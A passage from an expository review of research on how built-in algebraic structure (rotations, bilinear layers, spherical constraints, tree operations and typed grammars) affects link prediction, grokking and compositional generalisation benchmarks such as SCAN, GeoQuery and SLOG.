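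A rotation also takes each entity to exactly one point, whereas a relation such as "child" can have several correct answers. Sun and colleagues' results on FB15k, a set of facts from Freebase, show some effect of this limit. RotatE scored lower than ComplEx at predicting the tail when one head has many tails, and at predicting the head when one tail has many heads. It scored higher in the other six categories, including those for many-to-many relations. RotatE ranks entities by their distance from the point the rotation leads to, so several correct answers can rank highly if they are near it.

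### How much of the gain came from the algebra

Researchers usually measure link prediction by the mean reciprocal rank. They hide one entity of a test fact, rank all the candidates by score, and give the model 1 point if the hidden entity comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and 1/10 if it comes tenth. They leave other known correct answers out of the ranking. The mean reciprocal rank is the average over all test questions. The standard benchmarks include FB15k-237, with 237 relations from Freebase, and WN18RR, with 11 relations from WordNet. Both exclude the inverse relations that had made earlier versions too easy. In the original FB15k, about 81% of the test facts followed from a training fact that directly linked the same two entities.

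RotatE scored 0.338 on FB15k-237, compared with 0.294 for TransE and 0.247 for ComplEx. But Sun and colleagues had taken the last two scores from earlier papers, and had trained RotatE with an improved method that concentrated on the false facts the model currently scored highest. When they trained the other two models in the same way, ComplEx reached 0.319 and TransE 0.332, which reduced RotatE's lead over TransE from 0.044 to 0.006.

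In *You Can Teach an Old Dog New Tricks!*, Ruffinelli, Broscheit and Gemulla (2020) trained five models, including RESCAL, with a much wider choice of settings than earlier studies had used. For most models they tried about 200 random configurations on each benchmark, covering different loss functions, optimisers and vector sizes, and then refined the best one in 20 further trials. They quoted RotatE's published scores but didn't retrain it. In *Oracle, will I ever learn?* (September 2026), Méroué, Gandon and Monnin did include RotatE. They trained each model 20 times, using tuned settings for these two benchmarks from the 2020 study's software.

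| | FB15k-237: early result | Retrained, 2020 | 2026 | WN18RR: early result | Retrained, 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | 0.270 | 0.357 | 0.36 | 0.420 | 0.467 | 0.50 |
| TransE | 0.294 | 0.313 | 0.31 | 0.226 | 0.228 | 0.24 |
| ComplEx | 0.247 | 0.348 | 0.35 | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.51 |
| RotatE | 0.338 | – | 0.33 | 0.476 | – | 0.51 |

Méroué and colleagues left out test facts about entities that were absent from training, which probably explains why their WN18RR scores are all slightly higher.

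RESCAL gained 0.087 on FB15k-237 without any change to its algebra, about twice RotatE's original lead over TransE. Ruffinelli and colleagues found that the loss function mattered most. The best configuration of every model used cross-entropy, which compares each correct answer with the alternatives, whereas RESCAL originally used squared error. In the 2026 comparison, RESCAL is ahead of RotatE on FB15k-237 and just behind it on WN18RR. On a third benchmark, CoDEx-S, ComplEx scored 0.46, RotatE 0.42 and RESCAL 0.40, but RotatE had to use settings borrowed from FB15k-237. Rotations need far fewer numbers per relation than full matrices, but they don't reliably predict missing facts better.

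However, tuning barely improved TransE on WN18RR, where its score stayed at about half that of the other models. Symmetric relations are common in WN18RR, and TransE can't represent them properly, so its low score seems to be a real effect of its algebra.

A mismatch doesn't lower a model's score if the data never expose it. DistMult always gives a triple and its reverse the same score, so it can't represent a relation's direction. On FB15k it still did about as well as RotatE. Sun and colleagues explain that most relations there link entities of different types. DistMult gives (Obama, nationality, USA) and (USA, nationality, Obama) the same score, but no test question asks for the nationality of the USA. On WN18, where almost every entity is a word, DistMult fell well behind RotatE. The benchmarks may hide the problem with Ann's father and mother-in-law in the same way, since a model loses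 points for it only if the questions require both orders.

Sun and colleagues also used Countries, a small data set that tests composition directly. In its hardest task, the model has to work out a country's region from a neighbouring country's subregion and that subregion's region. Trained the same way, TransE scored 0.96, RotatE 0.95 and ComplEx 0.88, where chance is 0.5. These scores fit the idea that an algebra with composition helps when the task needs it, but they don't show that a model can chain relations with different angles. "Located in", like "ancestor", must have an angle of 0°, and the rule that neighbours share a region forces "neighbour" to 0° as well. A model that satisfied the rules exactly would give every country the same embedding as its region, so good scores on Countries require grouping countries by region.

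### Clock arithmetic and card shuffling

It is easier to check whether an algebra fits a task with small networks on artificial tasks, because researchers know the exact rules. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Rotations match this task exactly. If each hour is a turn of 30°, then 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°, and their sum, 420°, is the same direction as 60°, which is 2. Plane rotations commute, which is fine here because the order of the numbers doesn't change their sum.

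S5 is the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and the task is to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as two in a row. The order of the two matters. For example, swapping the first two cards in ABCDE and then the second and third gives BCADE, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE.

On such tasks, networks often get all the training examples right quickly while still failing on the held-out ones. Their held-out accuracy rises to nearly 100% only after much more training. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

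### Layers that multiply

An ordinary layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a fixed curve, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A bilinear layer computes two sets of weighted sums and multiplies them together, number by number:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

A bilinear layer suits adding angles because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and it can compute these products directly, while a ReLU layer can only approximate them. The bilinear layer can also handle non-commutative tasks, because W and V can treat the two inputs differently.

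Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared bilinear layers with ordinary ones of matched size in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*. One task was addition modulo 97. They trained on 90% of the 9,409 pairs and stopped when accuracy on the remaining pairs reached 99.9%, or after 2,000 passes through the data. They report no advantage in held-out accuracy for the bilinear network on this task, but the networks differed in what they had learned.

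To measure this, they broke each network's table of answers into waves of different frequencies and computed the entropy, which is higher when the table is spread more evenly over the waves. The true addition table is spread evenly over 97 waves and has an entropy of about 4.6. The bilinear network reached about 3.5, equivalent to an even spread over about 33 waves, while the ReLU network stayed below 2, equivalent to fewer than eight.

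Nema and colleagues take the low entropy as a sign of memorisation. That seems doubtful, because a network can add correctly with only a few frequencies. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, kept only the five strongest frequencies in networks that had learned addition modulo 113, and the networks still got more than 99% of the held-out pairs right. Five equally strong frequencies would give an entropy of about 2.3. The bilinear network's table is more like the true one, but this needn't make the network better at addition.

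Another task was to step from each number to the next around a cycle of 400. Nema and colleagues put each network's probabilities into a table and multiplied the table by itself to predict many steps ahead. The bilinear network's table gave accurate predictions for about 80 steps, while those of the ordinary networks failed before 10. It isn't clear that multiplication caused this large difference. There was only one function to learn, so one of the two factors in the bilinear network was constant, which made the layer linear. The test also depends on how confident each network is. If the researchers had taken the most likely answer at every step, any network that got all the single steps right could have followed the cycle indefinitely.

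The tasks with continuous motion come from Lie groups, sets of smooth transformations such as rotations in three dimensions. Unlike rotations in a plane, three-dimensional rotations don't generally commute. The networks received an object's angular velocity and its orientation, given as a four-number vector of length 1, and had to predict the next orientation. Across 200 successive predictions, the bilinear network kept the vector's length close to 1, while the ordinary networks drifted or became unstable. The result was similar on a related task with flows that should preserve area.

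The match here is very close, because the formula that generated the training data multiplies orientation by velocity. But the length of the orientation vector is an imperfect test of whether a network has learned that formula, because the formula itself lengthens the vector. At an angular velocity of 1 and the paper's time step of 0.1, the vector grows by about 0.1% per step, or 28% over 200 steps.

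They also tested whether multiplication keeps the parts of a task separate. The target was the sum of two products, one between the first and second blocks of the input and the other between the second and third. Most units in the ReLU network responded to all three blocks. Each active unit in the bilinear network handled one product, and removing the units for the first product deleted almost all of it while preserving over 90% of the second. The bias did produce separate parts here, but the task itself consisted of products.

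### Keeping vectors on a sphere

Yildirim's own experiment used a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each input symbol, and every layer adds its results to these vectors, which can make them longer. Yildirim rescaled the vectors to length 1 before each part of a layer and after each addition, which kept them on a sphere. The output scores depended only on the angles between vectors and were scaled by 10. Yildirim reasoned that modular addition needs only angles, and that a network free to vary the vectors' lengths can use the lengths to memorise examples.

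The networks had one layer and vectors of 128 numbers. They trained on 30% of the pairs and were tested on the remaining 70%. The table gives the number of passes through the training data before the networks generalised, averaged over ten runs. The spherical networks here trained without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights.

| Task | Ordinary transformer | Spherical transformer |
|---|---|---|
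| Addition modulo 113, low learning rate | 54,160 | 2,480 |
| Addition modulo 113, higher learning rate | 7,800 | 820 |
| Multiplication modulo 113 (to 95% accuracy) | 28,220 | 2,200 |
| S5 | 39,900, in 8 of 10 runs | no success in 10 runs of 100,000 |

On addition, the spherical networks generalised 22 times sooner at the low learning rate and about 10 times sooner at the higher one. Multiplication gave a similar result, which makes sense because the nonzero numbers modulo 113 also form a cycle under multiplication. The ordinary networks eventually learned the same kind of solution, based on a few frequencies, from the same examples. So for these tasks the bias shortened training but did not reduce the number of examples needed. Raising the learning rate alone made the ordinary network generalise seven times sooner.

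On S5, the spherical networks got every training pair right, but their accuracy on the test pairs stayed near chance. Yildirim concludes that the constraint helps only when it matches the symmetry of the task, because a constraint that improved training in general should have helped on S5 too.

This failure has a different cause from RotatE's. RotatE's operations commute, so it can't represent two different results for the two orders, whatever its training. Requiring vectors to have length 1 doesn't make operations commute, and an exact representation of S5 is possible on the sphere because rearranging five coordinates never changes a vector's length. The spherical transformer fitted pairs in both orders during training, but it didn't find a solution that worked for new pairs.

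Another constraint that Yildirim tried comes closer to removing order. It gives all symbols equal weight, instead of letting the transformer's attention learn how much each one contributes. The ordinary network then learned modular addition without the long delay. On S5 it learned no faster than before, but its accuracy peaked at about 99%. A network that ignored order would have to give the same answer for both orders of a pair, and because only 5.8% of the pairs in S5 commute, it could get at most 53% of all pairs right. Some information about order must therefore have reached the network, perhaps through the codes that mark each symbol's position.

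A less rigid constraint might avoid the failure on S5. Yildirim contrasts the spherical transformer with nGPT, a language model that also keeps its vectors on a sphere but learns extra scaling factors that let it work around the restriction. nGPT reportedly trained 4 to 20 times faster than a standard transformer. Better settings might also help, as they did for RESCAL, which looked like a weak model for years before anyone trained it well. At the learning rates used for addition, every network failed on S5, and the ordinary ones began to succeed only when Yildirim raised the rate. The spherical networks may need a different rate again, or an output scale other than 10.

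## Networks that compute on trees stored as tensor products

A rotation or a multiplication can combine two vectors, but many tasks involve parts nested inside other parts. In "the cats sleep", "the" and "cats" form a phrase, and that phrase and the verb form the sentence. A tree can represent this nesting. In *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced the Differentiable Tree Machine (DTM), a network that turns one tree into another. It stores each tree as a TPR, with positions in the tree as roles and the labels at those positions as fillers. It can change trees only through three built-in operations, and it learns which operations to apply, to which trees and in what order.

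### Taking trees apart and joining them

The operations come from the programming language Lisp. *Left* extracts everything under the root's left branch, *right* does the same for the right branch, and *cons* joins two trees under a new root.

They are easiest to follow in the notation of sDTM (sparse DTM), a later version that Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024) described in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*. sDTM stores a tree as a list of filled positions, each with an address and a content vector. The root has address 1. Every other address, written in binary, gives the path from the root. The digits after the leading 1, read from right to left, are the branches to take, with 0 for left and 1 for right. Address 6 is 110 in binary, so the digits after the leading 1 are 10, and the path goes left and then right.

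Moving a subtree then takes only simple arithmetic on the addresses:

- *Left* keeps the even addresses and halves them.
- *Right* keeps the odd addresses except 1, subtracts 1 and halves the result.
- *Cons* doubles the addresses of its first tree, doubles those of its second tree and adds 1, and puts a new label at address 1.

For example, the network can put the verb of "the cats sleep" first, as many logical notations do, by extracting the two halves of the sentence and joining them in the opposite order.

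| Address | Path from root | Original tree | *Left* of original | *Right* of original | *Cons* of the right and left parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | sentence | phrase | sleep | logical form |
| 2 | left | phrase | the | | sleep |
| 3 | right | sleep | cats | | phrase |
| 4 | left, left | the | | | |
| 5 | right, left | | | | the |
| 6 | left, right | cats | | | |
| 7 | right, right | | | | cats |

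None of the three operations depends on what the labels are. If "dogs" replaced "cats", the same steps would move it to address 7, even if the network had never processed the word before. The operations don't depend on the phrase's size either, so a phrase with five adjectives moves the same way as one with none.

The original DTM does the same with TPRs. Its role vectors are orthonormal, and each operation multiplies the whole tree by fixed matrices that move every filler from its old role to its new one.

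### Learning a sequence of operations

Gradient descent needs small changes in the network's parameters to produce small changes in the output, but a choice between *left* and *right* is discrete. DTM therefore performs all three operations at every step and takes a weighted sum of the results, with weights that add up to 1. If the weights in the example were 0.7 for *left*, 0.2 for *right* and 0.1 for *cons*, the new root would be 0.7 × phrase + 0.2 × sleep + 0.1 × logical form, and address 7 would hold 0.1 × cats. This mixture isn't an ordinary linguistic tree, but it is a valid vector, and training can adjust the weights gradually.

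A full step works as follows:

1. The network compresses every tree in its memory into a short vector.
2. A transformer layer reads these vectors and chooses the weights of the three operations, the label for a new root, and how much of each stored tree to use as input for each operation.
3. The built-in operations produce a blended tree, which the network adds to its memory.

The tree from the last step is the answer. By the end of training the weights are nearly all 0 or 1, so a researcher can read the steps as a short program. Soulos and colleagues found that one such program could insert words, which none of the operations seems to allow. The network has to add "was" and "by" to turn a logical form into a passive sentence. It learned to take the right branch of a tree that had none, which gives an empty tree, and then to use *cons* on two empty trees with the new word as the root.

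Blending is essential during training. When the researchers made the network choose a single operation at each step, its accuracy was 0%, even on the training examples. When they let it blend operations but made it choose single trees as inputs, its accuracy averaged about 9% on ordinary test examples. The reported spread implies that one run in five reached about 44% and the others stayed at zero.

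### Separate benefits from the roles and the operations

The first tests used artificial tasks such as converting sentence trees to logical forms. Each task had 10,000 training examples and two difficult test sets, one with adjectives absent from training and one with longer strings of adjectives that filled new positions in the tree. On three of the four tasks, DTM got everything right in all five runs. The table gives average accuracy on one of these, which converts between active sentences and logical forms.

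| Network | New adjectives | New positions and lengths |
|---|---|---|
| DTM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DTM that learns its own operations | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Tree2Tree LSTM | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Tree Transformer | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary transformer | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the networks scored at least 0.99 on test examples like those in training. The network in the second row kept the role–filler code but started with random matrices in place of *left*, *right* and *cons*. It still handled new adjectives, since its matrices moved positions without changing their contents. But it failed on most new structures, presumably because training did little to teach it how to move positions that were always empty in the training examples. So in this experiment, separating roles from fillers was enough for new words, but new structures also required the built-in operations.

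The Tree2Tree LSTM and the Tree Transformer also receive trees, but process them with ordinary learned layers. Their low scores suggest that supplying the tree helps little without operations that follow its structure.

These tasks suit DTM very well, since a short sequence of its own operations solves each one and the input and output use the same words. DTM did slightly worse, at about 94%, on the task that matches its design most closely, where the input specifies a sequence of *left* and *right* steps. The other networks got between 47% and 74% on that task's difficult test sets.

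### Why tensor products run out of memory

A TPR reserves space for every position a tree could have, whether or not anything fills it. A binary tree that extends D levels below its root has 2^(D+1) − 1 possible positions:

- 511 for D = 8
- 2,047 for D = 10
- 32,767 for D = 14
- 131,071 for D = 16

With a separate role for each position and 128 numbers per filler, a representation with room for trees of depth 16 takes up 131,071 × 128, or about 16.8 million numbers, even if only the root is filled. The layer that compresses trees for the transformer needs a weight for each pair of input and output numbers. If its output has 256 numbers, it needs 4.3 billion weights, which take up about 17 gigabytes at four bytes each. DTM couldn't process data sets with trees this deep, even one example at a time.

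sDTM stores only the filled positions, so the memory for a tree grows with its actual size. Mathematically, its code is still a TPR in which every role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Smolensky had hoped that similar roles would have similar vectors, so that a network could transfer what it learned about one position to another. sDTM gives this up, although DTM's perpendicular role vectors had no such similarities either.

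Soulos and colleagues credit attention pooling, which replaced the large compression layer, for the reduction from 72 million parameters to 1 million, although this is often assumed to come from the sparse code. Attention pooling attaches each filled node's path to its content, then takes a weighted average of the nodes. The same weights process every node, so the number of weights no longer depends on how many positions a tree could have.

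Memory use on the task of converting between active sentences and logical forms fell only from 12.3 to 9.7 gigabytes. This is partly because blending never gives *cons* a weight of exactly zero, so each step fills more positions with low-weight copies. Keeping only the 1,024 strongest nodes reduced memory use to 1.8 gigabytes, but average accuracy on new structures fell from 100% to 86%.

### Commands and held-out combinations

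SCAN, the task of translating commands into actions, is a standard test of compositional generalisation that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018. "Jump twice and turn left", for example, becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. Other words change the order of the actions or their direction, such as "after", "opposite" and "around". The rules are completely regular, so researchers can hold out particular kinds of combination:

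- **Random split.** The test commands are new but of the same kind as the training commands.
- **One-shot word.** "Jump" appears in a single training example, and the test uses it in longer commands such as "jump twice".
- **Unseen word.** "Jump" never appears in training.
- **Length.** The test sequences are longer than any in training.
- **Template.** Training leaves out a whole pattern. In a version that *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) describes, networks learn "walk right" and "jump around left" and have to work out "jump around right".
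- **Maximum compound divergence (MCD).** Individual words are equally common in training and testing, but their combinations differ as much as possible.

The MCD split is particularly hard because it changes many combinations at once. According to *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), a method that adds recombined fragments to the training data reached 82% on the "jump" and "around right" splits but less than 52% on MCD.

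SCAN's inputs and outputs are sequences, so they must be converted to trees for sDTM. The model treats each word of the command as a tree with only a root and builds the output using only *cons*. The researchers tried two kinds of target trees in training. For one, they wrote a parser that grouped the actions according to SCAN's own structure. For the other, they placed the actions from left to right at the bottom of a tree.

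The table compares the version with parsed outputs to an ordinary transformer and to NQG, a hybrid system that learns a grammar. The paper's main results are the best of five runs on the test set, but the appendix gives averages for sDTM.

| SCAN split | Transformer, best run | NQG | sDTM, best run | sDTM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One-shot word | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
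| Unseen word | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Length | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Template | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| MCD | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The best run can be far from typical. On the template split, the best score was 0.95, but the average was 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the other four runs scored about zero. Soulos and colleagues explain that some runs get stuck early and never learn the training examples properly. A user could discard those runs without looking at the test set. But choosing the run with the best test score can also hide differences between runs that learned the training examples equally well.

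The original DTM, adapted to sequences in the same way, scored zero on every SCAN split, including the random one. It too built its outputs with *cons* alone, and the researchers attribute the difference in performance to attention pooling. A suitable algebra therefore did not help until the network could extract enough information from its trees to select which ones to join.

### New words

The largest gain is on the unseen word, but this isn't compositional generalisation in the strict sense, which requires every part to appear in training. No network could learn that "jump" becomes JUMP without an example, so the researchers made the output words identical to the input words. The network then only has to move the new word to the right places. An ordinary transformer learns a separate output score for each word, and training never rewards it for producing the unseen one. sDTM can move the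 word's vector without having learned anything about it, but the researchers found that it succeeds on the unseen word only if training leaves the word vectors at their random starting values.

The one-shot word is a fairer test of combination, and sDTM's best run again beat the transformer's, with an accuracy of 0.99 against 0.08. But the tree operations weren't sufficient for this result. sDTM also trained with random noise added to its word vectors, which discourages it from relying on their exact values. In the version without parsed outputs, the noise raised accuracy on the one-shot word from 0.00 to 0.87. The settings listed for the transformer don't include this noise, so part of the gap may come from the training method.

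FOR2LAM also tests new names, but the task is to translate small programs from a language based on step-by-step instructions into one based on functions. Training used only the variable names x and y, and the test replaced every x with z. sDTM translated 43% of the test programs correctly on average and 61% in its best run, while the best transformer got 3%. All of the models were perfect on programs with the familiar names. sDTM's drop from 100% to 43% is still surprising, because operations that only moved subtrees around should treat z exactly like x. However, the transformer that chooses sDTM's operations also receives information about the labels, so an unfamiliar name can change its choices.

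### Longer outputs

On SCAN's length split, sDTM scored 0.75 at best with parsed output trees and only 0.06 without them, about the same as the ordinary transformer. The parse matters because it lets a single *cons* join two sequences, however long they are. Suppose one part of a command produces three actions and another produces one. If the output tree has a branch for each part, one *cons* joins them. If the actions are instead laid out side by side, the first three fill three of the four places at the bottom of a small tree, and the fourth has to go into the gap. *Cons* can't do this in one step, because it puts the two trees on separate branches. The steps needed to join two sequences therefore depend on their lengths, and the network has to learn the steps for different lengths separately.

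So *cons* helped with length generalization when someone who knew SCAN's rules had also supplied suitable trees. The training outputs had to be parsed, but the inputs didn't, which is useful in practice.

Another problem with length is that ordinary networks learn when to stop. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained on many small artificial grammars, in which outputs had at most eight symbols. The transformer got 95% of the benchmark questions right, but when given the first eight symbols of a longer correct answer, it stopped there with a probability of at least 0.98. It also often failed to chain two rules, even when it could answer both parts separately.

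### New combinations of operations

sDTM did no better than an ordinary transformer on MCD, where its best run got 3%. *Cons* can join any two trees, but a transformer still has to choose which trees to join and in what order, and that choice must also generalise. For a new arrangement of "twice", "around" and "after", the right sequence of steps may itself be new. Soulos and colleagues warn that sDTM can inherit the weaknesses of the transformer inside it, which seems the most likely explanation here. The design guarantees that *cons* will join the chosen trees correctly. It does not guarantee that the network will choose the right ones.

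NQG also builds structure into this choice. It searches the training data for paired grammar rules, such as one that turns "x twice" into the actions for x, written twice. A neural network then selects among the derivations. Such a rule applies to any x, including a long phrase, and NQG scored 1.00 on the one-shot word, length and MCD splits. It scored zero on the template split, perhaps because its search found no rule that covered the missing pattern. The transformer had a perfect score on that split.

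The grammar search is also hard to apply elsewhere. When converting between active sentences and logical forms, NQG got only 45% of ordinary test examples right. On FOR2LAM, finding the rules took 42 hours even from a sample of 1,000 examples, and preparing the training data would have taken another week. A related system, NQG-T5, falls back on a pretrained language model when the grammar gives no answer.

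### Questions about geography

GeoQuery pairs questions that people asked about US geography with database queries. It is much less regular than SCAN and has only about 440 to 600 training examples, depending on the split.

| GeoQuery split | Transformer, best run | sDTM, best run | sDTM, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Length | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Template | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
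| Maximum divergence | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Soulos and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from small differences between the networks, because every network also made errors on the random split. Their caution is reasonable for the length and maximum divergence splits, but the gap on the template split is too large to dismiss. sDTM's score fell 53 percentage points from the random split to the template split, while the transformer's fell only nine. Networks with similar scores on familiar queries can therefore differ greatly on new ones, and here the transformer, which has no built-in tree operations, did better. NQG scored 0.62 on templates, closer to the transformer than to sDTM.

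The researchers suggest that more data might let sDTM find GeoQuery's underlying structure. They may be right, but a main reason for building in structure was to reduce the amount of data needed. When a task's structure is irregular and examples are few, the network still has to learn how to assemble the right query from an English question.

### Newer results on the same tests

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on these benchmarks. They compared training on the correct answers with a method that also rewarded the models for answers they generated. On SCAN's length split, accuracy ranged from 12% to 23%, below sDTM's average of 34% with parsed outputs. On GeoQuery's template split, it ranged from 50% to 78%, above sDTM's 20%, although the query format and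 the exact split may differ. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do. The results fit the earlier pattern, in which tree operations help with regular commands and flat networks handle varied questions better.

Supplying more structure can bring SCAN accuracy close to 100%. Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025) presented MIRAGE in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*. It uses an explicit, prioritized list of grammar rules. A small transformer applies one layer of rules at a time, and a separate program stores the intermediate results. With a complete grammar, MIRAGE got over 99% on every split they tested, including length and the one-shot word, but they didn't test MCD. When they randomly shifted the argument positions in the rules by one or two, accuracy on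 the full task fell from 99.6% to less than 0.1%. An ordinary transformer that received the same rules as extra input got only 16% on length, so a correct grammar helps only if the network can apply it.

### Finding the roles

Trees have an obvious set of roles, since each position can be one, but designers of other TPR networks often have to supply the roles by hand. In *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) found that a layer using supplied roles and fillers had lower error on new combinations than an ordinary attention layer, but they tested only single layers. Most real data has no marked roles, so a network has to extract them from the input.

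This is difficult because the network has to produce fillers, roles and unbinding vectors that match. If a new combination changes any of these, the algebra will return the wrong answer even though it is exact.

Attention-based Iterative Decomposition (AID), by Park, Choi and Lee (2024), is a module that improves this step in existing TPR networks. It works in rounds:

1. The network makes a first guess at each role and filler from the whole input.
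2. The roles and fillers compete for each feature of the input, with shares that sum to 1.
3. Each role or filler is updated with a weighted average of the features it won, and the competition repeats, usually two or three times.

Each slot always has the same function, so a slot intended for a filler can't serve as a role in another example. Competition discourages two slots from using the same feature.

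AID improved a TPR network called Fast Weight Memory (FWM) in every version of a memory task with pairs of words. The network reads a list of pairs and then has to recall the second word of a pair when it receives the first. In the hardest version, first words from group A appear only with second words from group C during training, and first words from group B appear only with second words from group D. The test pairs first words from A with second words from D.

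An analysis of the vectors suggests that FWM had difficulty because its code, though it separated the factors well, was unsuitable for unbinding. In a version of the task with more varied training pairs, the code scored 0.92 on a standard measure of disentanglement, which is high. But its role vectors for different words weren't at right angles, and its unbinding vectors didn't match the roles they were supposed to retrieve. AID corrected both faults, although it raised the disentanglement score only to 0.97.

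In another task, the network answers questions about short stories, such as where Sandra is after she moves from the office to the kitchen. The test questions use names that the network has seen in training, but only in other types of question. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over ten runs.

| Network | Familiar names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL (no role–filler code) | 3.71 | 8.72 |
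| TPR-RNN | 0.79 | 8.74 |
| TPR-RNN with AID | 0.69 | 5.61 |
| FWM | 0.79 | 2.85 |
| FWM with AID | 0.45 | 1.21 |

TPR-RNN made far fewer errors than Transformer-XL on familiar names but just as many on swapped ones, so its role–filler code gave it no advantage on the new combinations it was meant to handle. Adding AID reduced the errors of both TPR-RNN and FWM. A larger FWM without AID still made 2.16% errors on swapped names, so AID's extra parameters don't account for the whole gain.

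The results on other tasks are less consistent. On questions about simple images, AID raised accuracy from 69% to 99% for single objects and from 76% to 79% for relations between two objects. But when the same network had eight smaller attention heads instead of four, it reached 78% on the two-object questions without AID, and adding AID no longer helped on them. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, AID reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by only about 1%.

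In *Discrete Dictionary-based Decomposition Layer for Structured Representation Learning*, Park, Kim and Lee (2024), two of whom helped design AID, report that AID still fails to generalise to the unseen pairs in the hardest version of the memory task. Their new layer, D3, stores a dictionary of learned vectors for each kind of role. When it reads a new pair, it looks up the closest entries and builds the role mainly from them, so it can represent an unfamiliar combination using familiar components. Roles and unbinding vectors share a dictionary, which helps them match. D3 reached nearly 100% on the hardest version.

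D3 wasn't better in every case. On the stories with swapped names, it reduced TPR-RNN's error rate to 3.5%, but FWM's error rate was about 2% with D3, compared with 1.2% with AID. Using a dictionary for the fillers helped with stories and images but not with the memory task, and Park and colleagues say they don't fully understand when it will help.

These experiments mainly measure accuracy. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (Russin, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) instead compares the vectors of a standard transformer with those of a TP-Transformer. In a TP-Transformer, each attention head also produces a role vector and multiplies its output by that vector, element by element. Both models had learned to solve math problems from only the problems' text and answers.

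In an expression such as (4 + 2)/3, the plus sign has the intermediate result 6. If a network works out the parts separately, its vectors for plus signs with results of 6 and 7 should be closer together than those for 6 and 15. The distances between vectors correlated with the differences between results at an average of 0.310 for the TP-Transformer and 0.314 for the standard Transformer.

On the data set's own test of mixed arithmetic, however, the TP-Transformer got 83% right and the standard transformer got 61%. The TP-Transformer had trained for more than twice as many steps, so the role mechanism may not explain the whole difference. On expressions of the form a + b × c, the TP-Transformer got 92% right and the standard transformer got 38%. The TP-Transformer's vectors encoded the final sum more clearly than the standard transformer's did, but they encoded the product b × c less clearly.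 By this measure, the role vectors didn't make the network encode intermediate results more strongly overall.

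## Typed grammar operations for turning sentences into meanings

The tree operation *cons* can join any two trees, including pairs that make no sense together. Typed operations are more restrictive because each piece has a type that determines what it can combine with and what type the result has. In a grammar, types rule out many wrong readings of a sentence before training begins.

### Deriving a sentence

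In combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), a linguistic theory, a word's type also specifies which side its partner must be on. Noun phrases have the type NP, complete sentences have the type S, and slashes build further types from these. An expression of type X/Y combines with a Y on its right to form an X, while one of type X\Y combines with a Y on its left to form an X. "Sleep" has the type S\NP because it needs only a subject on its left to form a sentence. "Chase" has the type (S\NP)/NP because it combines first with an object on its right and then with a subject on its left.

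"Cats chase dogs" takes two steps:

| Left piece | Right piece | Result | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| chase: (S\NP)/NP | dogs: NP | chase dogs: S\NP | dogs are the theme (what the cats chase) |
| cats: NP | chase dogs: S\NP | cats chase dogs: S | cats are the agent |

The same types block other arrangements of the words:

- "Cats dogs" can't combine, because neither noun has a slash.
- In "chase cats dogs", the verb takes "cats" as its object, but it then needs a subject on its left and "dogs" is on its right.
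- In "cats dogs chase", the verb has nothing on its right to serve as an object.

Typed grammar operations give different meanings to "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", two valid sentences that have the same plain sum of word vectors.

Types also help with longer sentences. In "the cat on the mat slept", "on" combines with "the mat" to give NP\NP, a phrase that attaches to a noun phrase on its left to form another noun phrase. "The cat on the mat" is therefore an NP and can be the subject of "slept". If a parser instead combines "the mat" with "slept" to form an S, "on" lacks the noun phrase it needs, so no complete derivation has the mat sleeping. Li, Donatelli and colleagues found in *SLOG* (2023) that transformers often mistake the nearer noun for the subject.

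### A benchmark of unfamiliar structures

SLOG tests semantic parsing, the task of translating a sentence into a formal statement of its meaning. It extends an earlier benchmark, COGS, in which 18 of the 21 tests put familiar words into familiar structures. SLOG's 17 tests require new structures. It has 32,755 training examples and 1,000 sentences for each test.

| What changes | Training | Test |
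|---|---|---|
| Depth of nesting | up to two levels, and four | three levels, and 5 to 12 |
| Position of modifiers | Noah ate the cake on the plate | The cake on the table burned |
| Position of gaps | Ava fed the dog that Max found | Ava fed the dog that Max gave a bone to |
| Kind of question | What did the dog eat? Max said that the dog ate a cake | What did Max say that the dog found? |

A gap is a place where the listener has to supply a phrase from elsewhere in the sentence, such as "the dog" after "found" in the table's third row.

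The AM-Parser, which uses fixed operations to combine word meanings, got 70.8% right, compared with about 40% for two pretrained language models, T5 and LLaMA, and 27% for a transformer trained from scratch. On nested sentences whose answers were longer than any in training, the AM-Parser scored 100% and the transformers scored 0%.

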